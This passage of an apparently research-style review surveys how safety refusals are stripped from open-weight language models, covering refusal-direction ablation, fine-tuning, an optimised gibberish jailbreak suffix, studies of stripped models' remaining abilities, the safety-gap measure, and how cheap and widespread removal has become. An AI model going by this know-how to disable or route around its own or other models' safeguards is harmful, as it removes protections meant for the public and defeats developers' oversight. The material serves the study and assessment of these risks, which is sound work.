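The system prompt made little difference to Qwen, but with its system prompt in place, the ablated Llama-2 70B still withheld the harmful content in more than 95% of cases. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, though further tests suggested that the wording doesn't fully explain the gap. Developers who publish weights can't rely on this protection, because whoever runs the model chooses its system prompt. Still, the result shows that some models can refuse harmful requests after the refusal direction is removed.

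Unmodified models appear to use the direction as well. Some jailbreaks add a string of apparent gibberish to the end of a request, optimised by computer until the model complies. Arditi and colleagues tested one string that worked on Qwen 1.8B, measuring the model's activations on 128 harmful requests. With the string attached, the activations extended about as little along the refusal direction as they did for harmless requests. A random string of the same length did not have this effect. The components that normally wrote most strongly along the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the gibberish. The analysis covers only one string and one small model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

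Ablation is further evidence that safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't train the model on harmful answers, so the model can't have learned the information from them.

### Harm and refusal

A safety-trained model refuses harmful requests, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests could capture harmfulness, refusal, or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and use "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does. They think it might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept with a simple name.

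To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need cases in which a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected such cases for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and compared the activations at the end of the user's request with those just before the reply. When a model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they resembled those for requests that the model answers. So the activations mainly reflected harmfulness at the earlier point and refusal at the later one.

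Zhao and colleagues then calculated a direction at each point and designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answer no. They tended to answer yes when the researchers pushed the activations along the harm direction, but still tended to answer no when the push was along the refusal direction. Models also say no when they refuse a request, but here the answer meant that the request was harmless.

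Ablating the refusal direction therefore probably leaves the model's internal signal that a request is harmful in place. Fine-tuning does too, since Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful requests barely changed this signal. *Any-Depth Alignment* likewise found that the signal persists in the middle of harmful answers. Removal seems to break the link between the signal and the refusal.

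### Other directions with the same effect

The title of the 2024 paper suggests that refusal runs through a single direction. This could mean that removing one direction is enough to disable most refusals or, more strongly, that nothing else in the model produces refusal. An attacker only needs the weaker claim to be true. It doesn't imply the stronger one, because refusal could depend on several parts of the model, and removing any one of them could be enough to disable it.

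Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many other directions that control refusal. They ran an automated search for directions that meet two conditions: adding more of the direction makes refusals steadily more likely, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets these conditions. Each region is a cone, made up of all the combinations of several perpendicular directions in which none of the amounts is negative. Two directions produce every direction in the quarter-circle between them, and three produce every direction in a solid corner. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five dimensions. A cone contains infinitely many directions,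 so in this sense there is no single refusal direction.

The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these directions worked poorly. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, performance declined faster in the smaller ones. Larger models have longer lists of activations, which may leave room for more directions that control refusal.

A cone also doesn't prove that a model has several mechanisms for refusing, because all the cone's directions might act on the same one, even if they are at right angles to each other. In the toy case, the direction s = (0.6, −0.8) is at right angles to r. The dot product of s and h = (3, 1) is 1, and ablating r leaves it at 1. But this holds only at the moment of ablation. Later layers transform the activations, and what they add along s may depend on the component along r. When Wollschläger and colleagues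 ablated one refusal direction, a second one at right angles to it grew weaker in later layers, and the same happened the other way round.

They therefore set a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if ablating either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that met this standard and disabled refusals more often than random directions did. The effects of these directions also partly added up, which is hard to explain if they all act on a single mechanism. But the independent directions were weaker than the original, and each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the first had a success rate of roughly 36%.

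This is good evidence against the claim that refusal is one direction, but the search may have missed some mechanisms and exaggerated others. The search used the same target answers every time, which the researchers had produced using the original direction. Wollschläger and colleagues note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. A direction found by optimisation may also be one that a model rarely uses by itself. They constructed gibberish strings that weakened the first independent direction in Gemma 2 2B, which shows that a prompt can influence it, but not that ordinary refusals depend on it.

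Even so, ablating one direction was enough to greatly reduce refusals in the models Arditi and colleagues tested. If those models had contained several complete mechanisms for refusing, each able to take over from the others, the ablation would have had little effect, so any other mechanisms they had were mostly poor backups.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse some harmless requests, such as impossible tasks and incomplete questions. Testing only dangerous requests can't show whether all these refusals depend on the same direction.

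Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of request in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The kinds included hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks the model can't perform, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction, but it was close to 0 for several pairs. Directions for unsafe content were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

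This is consistent with the higher values that Son and colleagues found for refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety, because they used closely matched prompts and reported the layer with the most agreement.

Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With any of the directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of both. The refusals differed mainly in their wording. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete questions produced curt expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single knob that controls how often a model refuses, with the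 choice of direction affecting how it refuses.

These results come from pushes strong enough to make the model refuse almost everything, which hides differences between the directions, although weaker pushes produced broadly the same pattern. A clear exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete questions, which left both refusal rates near their starting level of about 50%.

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction taken from unsafe requests, the models mostly stopped refusing unsafe requests but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete, impossible or personal ones. Those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction. They also matter least to an attacker, who gains nothing from a model that answers an incomplete question as if it were complete.

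In a wider test, on a pool that mixed all the kinds of request, removing the same safety direction reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma. Even for a mixed pool, these figures are surprisingly low for a direction that supposedly ends most safety refusals, and the paper doesn't fully reconcile the two results. The 11 kinds have a common component, and removing that reversed between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals. So removing one direction can disable most refusals of many kinds, but not every direction calculated from harmful requests will have this effect.

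Joad and colleagues looked for the common component with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. They found a core of features active in all 11 kinds of refusal, and many more specific to one or a few kinds, such as features for legal disclaimers. The 11 directions would then be different combinations of largely the same features, which would explain how they can point different ways and still have similar effects.

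*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a similar division within the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B. One component produces refusals that mention the danger of the content, and the other produces more general deflections. The deflecting component's effect is detectable in much earlier layers. Ablating the danger component in a late layer changed the wording of refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request is dangerous. So part of what researchers call the refusal direction concerns how a refusal is phrased.

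### Refusal in other languages

A refusal direction that languages share could explain why the English training examples of Yang and colleagues also removed refusals in Chinese.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Russian and Thai. They calculated the refusal direction from the English requests alone, ablated it, and tested the models on 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rose substantially in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the languages. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, so removing one removes most of the others.

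The main exception was Yoruba, a West African language in which the models already refused much less often. Before ablation, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English.

Results from Yoruba alone couldn't establish whether this was typical of languages with little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The unmodified model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%, and ablating the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English from about 5% to 93%. Ablating the Bashkir direction left compliance in English almost unchanged at 6%, and ablating the Tajik direction raised it only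 to 33%. Neither of these two directions had a measurable effect even in its own language.

This is to be expected if the direction is related to refusal and not just to harm. If a model answers nine out of ten harmful requests in Tajik, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless Tajik requests reflects little refusal.

A model's safeguards can also be weaker in some languages than in others, even if those languages share a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues found that the activations for harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated in other languages than in English. On a measure where higher scores mean clearer separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. The later layers may respond to the same direction in both languages, but the signal is less reliable in German.

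The shared direction is probably much of what the languages have in common, but none of these experiments tested whether Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning acted on it.

### Larger models and the 24-model study

The largest model in the 2024 experiments had 72 billion weights, and Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for bigger or newer ones. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tested 24 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and about a trillion weights. All three work at Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model for authorised attacks on computer systems, so, unlike Arditi and colleagues, they tried to remove only refusals about cybersecurity.

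They had the most success with the largest model, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On their own test, the model's refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. It still refused all requests for explicit content, 88% of those for misinformation and 75% of those about violence, but only 44% of those that violated somebody's privacy. Removing refusals for a single subject this way would be impossible if refusal were literally one direction.

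The separation was less clean on prompts from established benchmarks, where the refusal rate fell from 88% to 51% for cybercrime and from 100% to 88% for chemical and biological requests. Hadetskyi and colleagues observed that the modified models complied best with requests similar to those used to calculate the direction, which probably explains much of the gap between the two tests. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so some replies they counted as compliance may have been useless.

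Hadetskyi and colleagues also found that refusal was spread widely across the layers of Kimi K2. In some of the older models, changing two or three middle layers had removed refusal about as effectively as changing all of them. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each token. They suggest that the unaffected networks can partly make up for a change elsewhere. This is a separate complication from the cones, which concern how many directions control refusal.

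The study sorts the models into three tiers according to how far their refusal rates fell under the same standard procedure.

| Susceptibility | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B |
| Partial | 7 | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 12B |
| Resistant | 5 | Mistral Large, Mistral Small, Qwen3-14B, Llama 4 Scout |

A model's size doesn't predict its tier. The refusal rate of Kimi K2 fell by 22.8 percentage points, while that of Mistral Large, which has about an eighth as many weights, didn't fall at all. Qwen3-8B's rate fell by 38.9 points, and the larger Qwen3-14B's by only 1.4.

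Hadetskyi and colleagues consider the method of safety training the best predictor, but this is doubtful because the study lists the same method for the two Qwen models, which ended up at opposite ends of the scale. With 24 models from ten developers, it is also hard to separate the effect of the training method from other differences between developers. The tiers are rough too, since the text describes GLM-4.7 as fully resistant while the list of models puts it in the partial tier.

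The name "resistant" for the lowest tier is misleading because it refers to only one procedure, which changed at most 30% of a model's layers and was meant to remove refusals on a single subject. A model could resist that procedure because its safeguards are robust, or because it doesn't represent cybersecurity separately enough to be targeted. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that other methods can remove Mistral Large's refusals, but that they do so on every subject at once. That is a drawback for a security company that wants to keep the other safeguards, but not for someone who wants to remove them all.

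## What a stripped model can still do

A model that has stopped refusing is useful to an attacker only if its answers are correct and get the attacker further than a textbook or a search engine would. The only direct effect of removing refusals is to make the model more willing to answer. Removal may also damage the model's ability to answer well, and it can't supply knowledge the model never had.

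Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, shows that a model can be willing to answer a harmful request without giving harmful help. He edited ten open-weight models in several ways and gave each edited version 972 harmful requests. One automatic judge decided whether a reply was a refusal and another whether it was harmful. Among the eight larger models, with 22 to 32 billion weights, the second judge rated 75.1% of the non-refusals as harmful. Some of the rest may be incomplete, because about two thirds of all non-refusals reached the length limit. Young also cites an experiment in which ablation raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

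### General ability after removal

In June 2026, a blogger compared Qwen3.5-27B with a stripped version that users had downloaded about 216,000 times. On MMLU, the stripped version scored 83.78%, 0.66 points below the original. Its score fell 1.42 points in the humanities and rose 0.48 points in the miscellaneous subjects. On TruthfulQA, a test whose questions have a popular but wrong answer, its score fell 5.75 points under one scoring rule and 6.87 under another.

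The MMLU loss could be noise. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for a single MMLU score, so two scores can easily differ by 0.6 by chance. The TruthfulQA loss is much larger, and Arditi and colleagues also saw a drop on that test in 2024. Perhaps its questions are close to subjects that safety training touches, or the stripped model agrees with popular beliefs more readily. The comparison doesn't show which. It also doesn't separate the effect of ablation from that of poor workmanship, since the publisher of the stripped version describes the method as crude. Both tests only check which of several given answers the model prefers, so they don't show whether it can still write a good answer of its own.

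*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights after ablating the refusal direction and, as a control, after ablating a random direction instead. Each version was tested on 1,000 questions. Five of the models changed by less than a point either way. Qwen3-32B fell from 74.7% to 72.6% without its refusal direction, but scored 74.8% without the random one. This drop is the only sign in the experiment that removing the refusal direction harms a model's other abilities, and with 1,000 questions it may be due to chance.

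A model's average score can hide serious damage to one ability. Across the 42 edited models in Young's 2026 study, the mean score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But one edited version of OLMo 2 lost 13.2 points on a programming test. A more thorough edit of Gemma 4 31B reduced refusals further but lowered its score on another programming test by 53 points.

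Young's 2025 comparison of models with 7 to 14 billion weights found that arithmetic was the most fragile ability. Scores on a set of school maths problems changed by between +1.51 and −18.81 points, depending on the model and the method. The worst case lost about a quarter of its original score. These problems take several steps, and a mistake in any of them spoils the answer, whereas a multiple-choice question about a fact, as in MMLU, takes only one. A long technical procedure has even more steps, so MMLU scores probably understate the damage to work an attacker might want done. Still, two of the methods changed the maths score by less than 0.3 points on average, so the damage is avoidable.

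Fine-tuning seems to do more harm than ablation, at least to answers the model has to write itself. Dombrowski and colleagues put 100 harmless trivia questions to Llama 3 models of several sizes and had another language model grade the replies. After fine-tuning, the replies typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original model's, with smaller losses in larger models. Ablation left the replies about as good as before. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed with either method. The fine-tuning experiments of 2023 that found almost no loss of ability relied on standard tests such as MMLU, which is multiple-choice, so they could have missed this kind of loss.

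This loss probably comes from the fine-tuning itself rather than from the models' increased compliance, because it also appeared when Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless examples. This sort of effect is why TamperBench, a test suite for tamper resistance, measures general ability as well as compliance.

In some legitimate work, removal can improve the output. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) covers translation and summarisation for criminal courts, where toning down the description of a crime is an error. Ablation cut the share of summaries that toned down the material from 12.3% to 3.7%, and lowered translation quality by only 0.01 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale. It also raised the success rate of harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%.

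### Side effects on judgement

Most tests of ability have right answers, so they don't measure how a model leans when the evidence is unclear. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) studied this by having models predict whether a share price would rise or fall over a week, a task that is close to a coin flip. It compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with a stripped version of each, with both stripped versions from the same publisher. All four models received the same analyst briefs and debate transcripts for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, and made each prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

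The two original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions on this task, so any difference between an original and its stripped version had to come from a side effect of the edit or from something else in the published files.

Both stripped models predicted a rise more often than their originals, Gemma by 12.2 percentage points and Qwen by 7.4. The Polish market's 15.4% rise over the period can't explain the gap, because each stripped model read the same evidence as its original. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. None of the models showed any skill at prediction.

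On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. When asked to criticise their own decision, both stripped models used fewer words expressing uncertainty, with Qwen's rate dropping from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words. This result is weaker because Fafuła settled the list of words only after the run. He had registered the prediction about optimism in advance, along with one about very low confidence that failed.

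Fafuła argues that this is unintended damage from the edit rather than a sign of less inhibited answers, because less inhibited answers should have been more confident in both families. That is plausible, but the study has no equivalent of the random-direction control, so it can't rule out that any edit of the same size would have shifted the predictions, even one unrelated to refusal. The optimism could also be part of a more general tendency to be agreeable, as Fafuła acknowledges. That tendency might fit the TruthfulQA losses too. The study covers one task in one language and uses stripped models from one publisher, which hasn't fully disclosed how it makes them.

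The effect is probably a mild disadvantage to an attacker, since overly optimistic advice about a plan would hardly help. But a shift of about ten points in predictions about shares is weak evidence of how a model would advise on anything else.

### Stripped models as security agents

An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools to read files or run commands. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four models with stripped versions of them on 30 small security tasks. The tasks used code with known flaws inside a closed test environment. An agent might have to find a flaw, check whether a program could reach it, or confirm that a repair worked. Each version attempted every task five times, and a program checked the results.

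| Model | Original | Stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The stripped Gemma models did better at security work, but the details don't support the conclusion that safety training had been holding the originals back. The original 31B model never visibly refused. It read the right files and then often failed to name the faulty code, and telling it that the work was authorised didn't help. The stripped models also did much better on ordinary programming tasks unrelated to security, so whatever had changed was broader than refusal.

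David and Gervais warn that a stripped model may differ from its original in compression, further training or the template that formats its input. Fafuła found an outdated template in a stripped Gemma 4 26B from another publisher. It garbled the instructions, so he had to discard the results and rerun that part of his study. A comparison between two downloaded models may therefore measure a formatting fault as much as the loss of refusals.

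The Qwen difference, three successes against eight in 150 attempts, could be chance. The stripped Llama model was worse than the original, failing through misuse of its tools in 124 of 150 attempts, compared with 35. In a test that only counted refusals, the removal would have looked successful.

No version of any model managed the hardest tasks, demonstrating that a flaw could be triggered and verifying a repair. Removing refusals didn't give these models an ability they lacked. But they have at most 31 billion weights, and their failures don't show that much larger models would fail too.

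### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measure a model's safety gap, which is the rise in its effective dangerous capability after its safeguards are removed. They calculate effective dangerous capability by multiplying accuracy by compliance. They measure accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 harmless questions on subjects related to weapons and cyberattacks.

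A hypothetical model answers 80% of the proxy questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, so its effective dangerous capability is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If someone strips it and it then complies with 90% at the same accuracy, that figure rises to 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, so the safety gap is 0.68. A smaller model with 50% accuracy and the same compliance rates would have a gap of 0.45 − 0.025, or about 0.43. Both models refuse at the same rates, but the larger model's refusals block more dangerous capability because it is more accurate.

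The Llama 3 models follow this pattern. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% in the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% in the one with 405 billion, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Removal did raise compliance with dangerous biology requests, from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. Most of the original models had an effective dangerous capability below 0.05, whatever their size. After removal, it grew with size, which widened the gap between the original and stripped versions. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights showed the same trend. A developer who tests only the safeguarded versions would see almost no difference in danger between a very small model and a very large one.

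The score after removal is what matters to an attacker, so a bigger gap between the scores before and after doesn't always mean a more dangerous model. A model with no safety training, for example, has a gap of zero. Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap than its relatives because it complied with far more requests before anyone altered it, but that doesn't make its release any safer.

Accuracy also includes lucky guesses. Guessing alone gives 25% accuracy, so a model that knows nothing would still have an effective dangerous capability of 0.24 at 95% compliance. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, the share of answers it knows is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. That share is 40% for the smallest Llama model and 80% for the largest. The largest therefore knows about twice as much, although its raw accuracy is only about 50% higher.

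A more serious weakness is that the test only requires the model to pick the right answer from four options, which is much easier than giving practical help. Someone attempting a difficult procedure needs to know what to do, in what order, and what went wrong when it fails. Trials with human participants come closer to measuring this kind of help.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are independent, meaning that the model is as likely to be right on the requests it answers as it would be on those it refuses. Suppose the invented model is only half stripped and complies with 50% of requests. The formula gives 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. The true figure would be 0.50 if the model complied only with requests it would get right, and 0.30 if it complied with all of the 20% it would get wrong. At 90% compliance, the formula gives 0.72 and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80.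 The assumption therefore matters more for a partly stripped model than for one that answers nearly everything.

The independence assumption can also fail if the method used to make a model comply reduces its accuracy. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this effect for jailbreak prompts, using questions with answers that a program can check. In one experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to restrict Llama 3.1 70B and then got past the restriction with several jailbreaks. On the hardest maths problems, one jailbreak reduced the model's accuracy by more than 80%, and two others by more than 40%. In those cases, accuracy measured without the jailbreak would greatly overstate the jailbroken model's accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring accuracy again after removing the safeguards, but only on harmless questions. They concede that their figure is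 too high if models are worse at answering dangerous ones.

A developer can get a better estimate by training a copy of its model to be dangerous and testing what it can do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before it released gpt-oss. Besides removing refusals, they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for the biology tasks. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests.

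OpenAI wanted to release the model it was evaluating, which is a reason for some caution about the result. But few attackers could match its training methods. The result gives a rough upper limit on what one model from August 2025 could do without its safeguards, and it doesn't cover the stronger open-weight models released since.

### How nearly free removal is

Removing a model's safeguards generally has little effect on its factual knowledge, and ablation generally does little harm to its overall quality. Fine-tuning can do more harm, and the fine-tuned Llama models wrote noticeably worse answers. Some edits also badly damaged maths or programming ability.

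But the risk depends on the best stripped copy in circulation, because an attacker can choose which one to use. Young compared his own edited models with eight stripped models that other people had published. Four of the eight refused less than his best version of the same model. For Qwen3.8-27B, the published version refused 1.4% of the harmful requests and his best refused 14.0%. The average ability of those four stayed within one point of the originals. A damaged copy mainly hurts people who download it without checking its ability. Checking takes some effort, because a quick automatic measure of how much an edit had disturbed a model didn't predict its loss of ability.

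How well stripped models handle long and difficult work is still largely untested. Someone who wanted a model's help through weeks of laboratory work would depend on its reasoning over many steps and its judgement when things went wrong. The evidence on those abilities comes from school maths, short programming exercises, small security tasks and predictions about Polish shares.

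## What removal costs in money, skill and time

Someone who removes a model's safeguards has to pay for computing, obtain prompts or training examples, and know how to do the removal. To use the result, they also need hardware that can run it, and they take some risk of being noticed. Most published prices cover only the computing paid for by the first person to strip a model. Anyone who later downloads the finished copy doesn't need the computing, data or skill for the removal.

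### Computing

Published prices range from a few cents to a few hundred dollars. The two figures from 2023 come from Qi and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues. The Llama 3 figures come from Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024), the Gemma 4 and gpt-oss figures from *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), and the Kimi K2.5 figure from a blog post, *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*.

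| Year | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | under $0.20 |
| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | under $200 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 8B | under $0.50 (5 minutes) |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | under $2.50 (45 minutes) |
| 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | $25, of which $16 for data |
| 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | $9, of which $5 for data |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion weights) | $650 for a whole study |

The price of removing the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights fell from under $200 to under $2.50 in a year. Both numbers are upper limits, so the eightyfold drop is only approximate. Volkov estimates that removal took hundreds of processor hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The newest methods he tried took one minute for the small Llama model and 30 minutes for the large one. He also removed the small model's safety training in half an hour on a free online service. His test measured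 how often the models attempted harmful requests, but not how good the answers were.

One graphics processor is enough for this because two techniques reduce the memory needed. Adjusting every weight of a 65-billion-weight model takes more than 780 gigabytes, far more than any single processor held in 2024. Low-rank fine-tuning avoids most of the memory needed beyond the model itself. Compression then shrinks the model, usually by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces a 70-billion-weight model from 140 gigabytes to 35.

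Volkov expected removal to become another 2 to 10 times cheaper in 2025. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) allows a rough check, with prices for low-rank add-ons unrelated to refusals. One for a model with 8 billion weights took 42 seconds on a processor that rented for about $2 an hour in December 2025. That comes to about two cents, so computing is now a negligible expense for small models.

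In the 2026 figures, the cost of training doesn't depend on model size alone. Gpt-oss-120b has almost four times as many weights as Gemma 4 31B, but training it cost $4, compared with $9 for Gemma. This is probably because gpt-oss-120b, like Kimi K2, uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Both prices are for weakening the models' refusals as a step in a search for jailbreaks, so removing refusals completely might cost somewhat more.

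Kimi K2.5 is the most expensive entry at $650, but that paid for a study that also looked at political bias in the model. The author guesses that repeating the analysis would cost at most $150. The other $500 or so went on working out how to handle a very large model that had been public for about a month, with almost no existing code to build on. A second researcher who had the first one's code wouldn't have to spend that $500.

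### Data and skill

For ablation, a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor are enough, according to Young.

Fine-tuning also needs answers. Volkov had two collections of question-and-answer pairs left over from earlier projects, one with about 5,000 pairs and the other with 18,000, and his prices leave out the cost of making them. But Yang and colleagues needed only 100 examples, and language models can write such data cheaply. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* spent more on data than on training for both of its models, but the larger data bill was only $16.

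Skill used to be the bigger obstacle. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removal once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Schwartz's company sells safety testing, and a $400 laptop can only handle a small model. Still, Young also notes that fully automated programs are publicly available. The process can take just a few minutes, according to the NPR report, which WXXI News carried as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

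Automation doesn't guarantee a good result. Young used an automated program to make all his edited models, and some were badly damaged. Removing safeguards from very large models also remains difficult. The Kimi study reports that "basically everything" had to be done from scratch.

Coding agents can supply some of the skill an attacker lacks. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (April 2026), Righetti, Lukosiute and Black reported that one of them, an AI engineer with no biology experience, used an agent to undo a safeguard in a specialised biological model in a weekend for about $760.

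An attacker without any of these skills can wait for someone else to remove the safeguards. By Volkov's count, a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B without safeguards appeared 20 days after Meta released the model. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release.

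### One removal, many users

A stripped model is a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing. If F is the one-off cost of stripping a model, n the number of people who use the result, and r what each of them pays to run it, then

average cost per user = F/n + r

If removal costs $200 and the model is downloaded 10,000 times, the cost per download, F/n, is two cents. For the stripped Qwen3.5-27B, which users had downloaded about 216,000 times, a $200 removal would come to less than a tenth of a cent per download. These averages are useful for comparing the cost of removal with its reach, but the person who strips the model pays all of F, often as a hobby or to attract attention, and downloaders pay none of it.

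Download counts can overstate n, because one user may fetch the same file several times and automated systems fetch files too. Most users also aren't attackers. NPR found people who used stripped models to make pornography, and the models have legitimate uses in security research. But the average, F/n, is trivial even at a thousand users.

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that published models could become more dangerous through research that makes fine-tuning cheaper and through research that lets more people share the cost. They had in mind fairly elaborate sharing, in which groups would train a model together over the internet, or each would train one component and combine the results. Sharing has turned out to be much simpler for refusal removal, since one person does all the work and uploads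 the modified model.

An attacker who has removed a model's safeguards can share the result without uploading the whole model. Volkov points out that low-rank fine-tuning produces an add-on of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of the original. The add-on is under a thousandth of the size of an uncompressed 70-billion-weight model.

#### How many there are

NPR counted over 6,000 ablated models on one hosting site in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The tenfold rise probably overstates the growth in models with their safeguards removed by any method. Ablation was new in 2024, and people had already been removing refusals by fine-tuning, so part of the increase comes from people using ablation instead.

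A broader count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), also included fine-tuned models. It started with 17,727 candidates from keyword searches and the pages of known publishers, and had a language model sort them. Of these, 12,360 were connected with removing safeguards:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
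| Harmful training datasets | 178 |

There were more than two compressed copies for every original. Compression lets a model run on cheaper hardware, and people who download these copies don't have to do that work either. The 178 datasets let people fine-tune a model without writing their own examples. The count also included 1,643 software projects that built in an uncensored model, recommended one or used one by default. People who install such a program may not need to know anything about models.

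An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000. Its figures are close to the later study's, but the two can't be used to measure change over the year because they define the category differently. The 2025 list includes models that never had safety training, among them Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model on the list. About 8% of the list, or roughly 900 models, had more than 10,000 downloads, so 10,000 is a realistic number for a popular model but far too high for a typical one.

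Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), found that the top 5% of publishers accounted for over 60% of downloads, and the top 20 for nearly 86%. A hosting site could cut off much of the supply by removing a small number of accounts, but anyone who had already downloaded the files would still have them. Qazinform reported in *Download AI models before it's too late* (November 2026) that a hosting site had taken down a modified version of GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy. Technology bloggers have been urging people to keep their own copies of open models in case access ends.

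### Hardware for the largest models

Copying doesn't reduce r, the cost of running the model. To run at a useful speed, a model generally has to fit in the memory of the machine's graphics processors, and the space it needs is roughly

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

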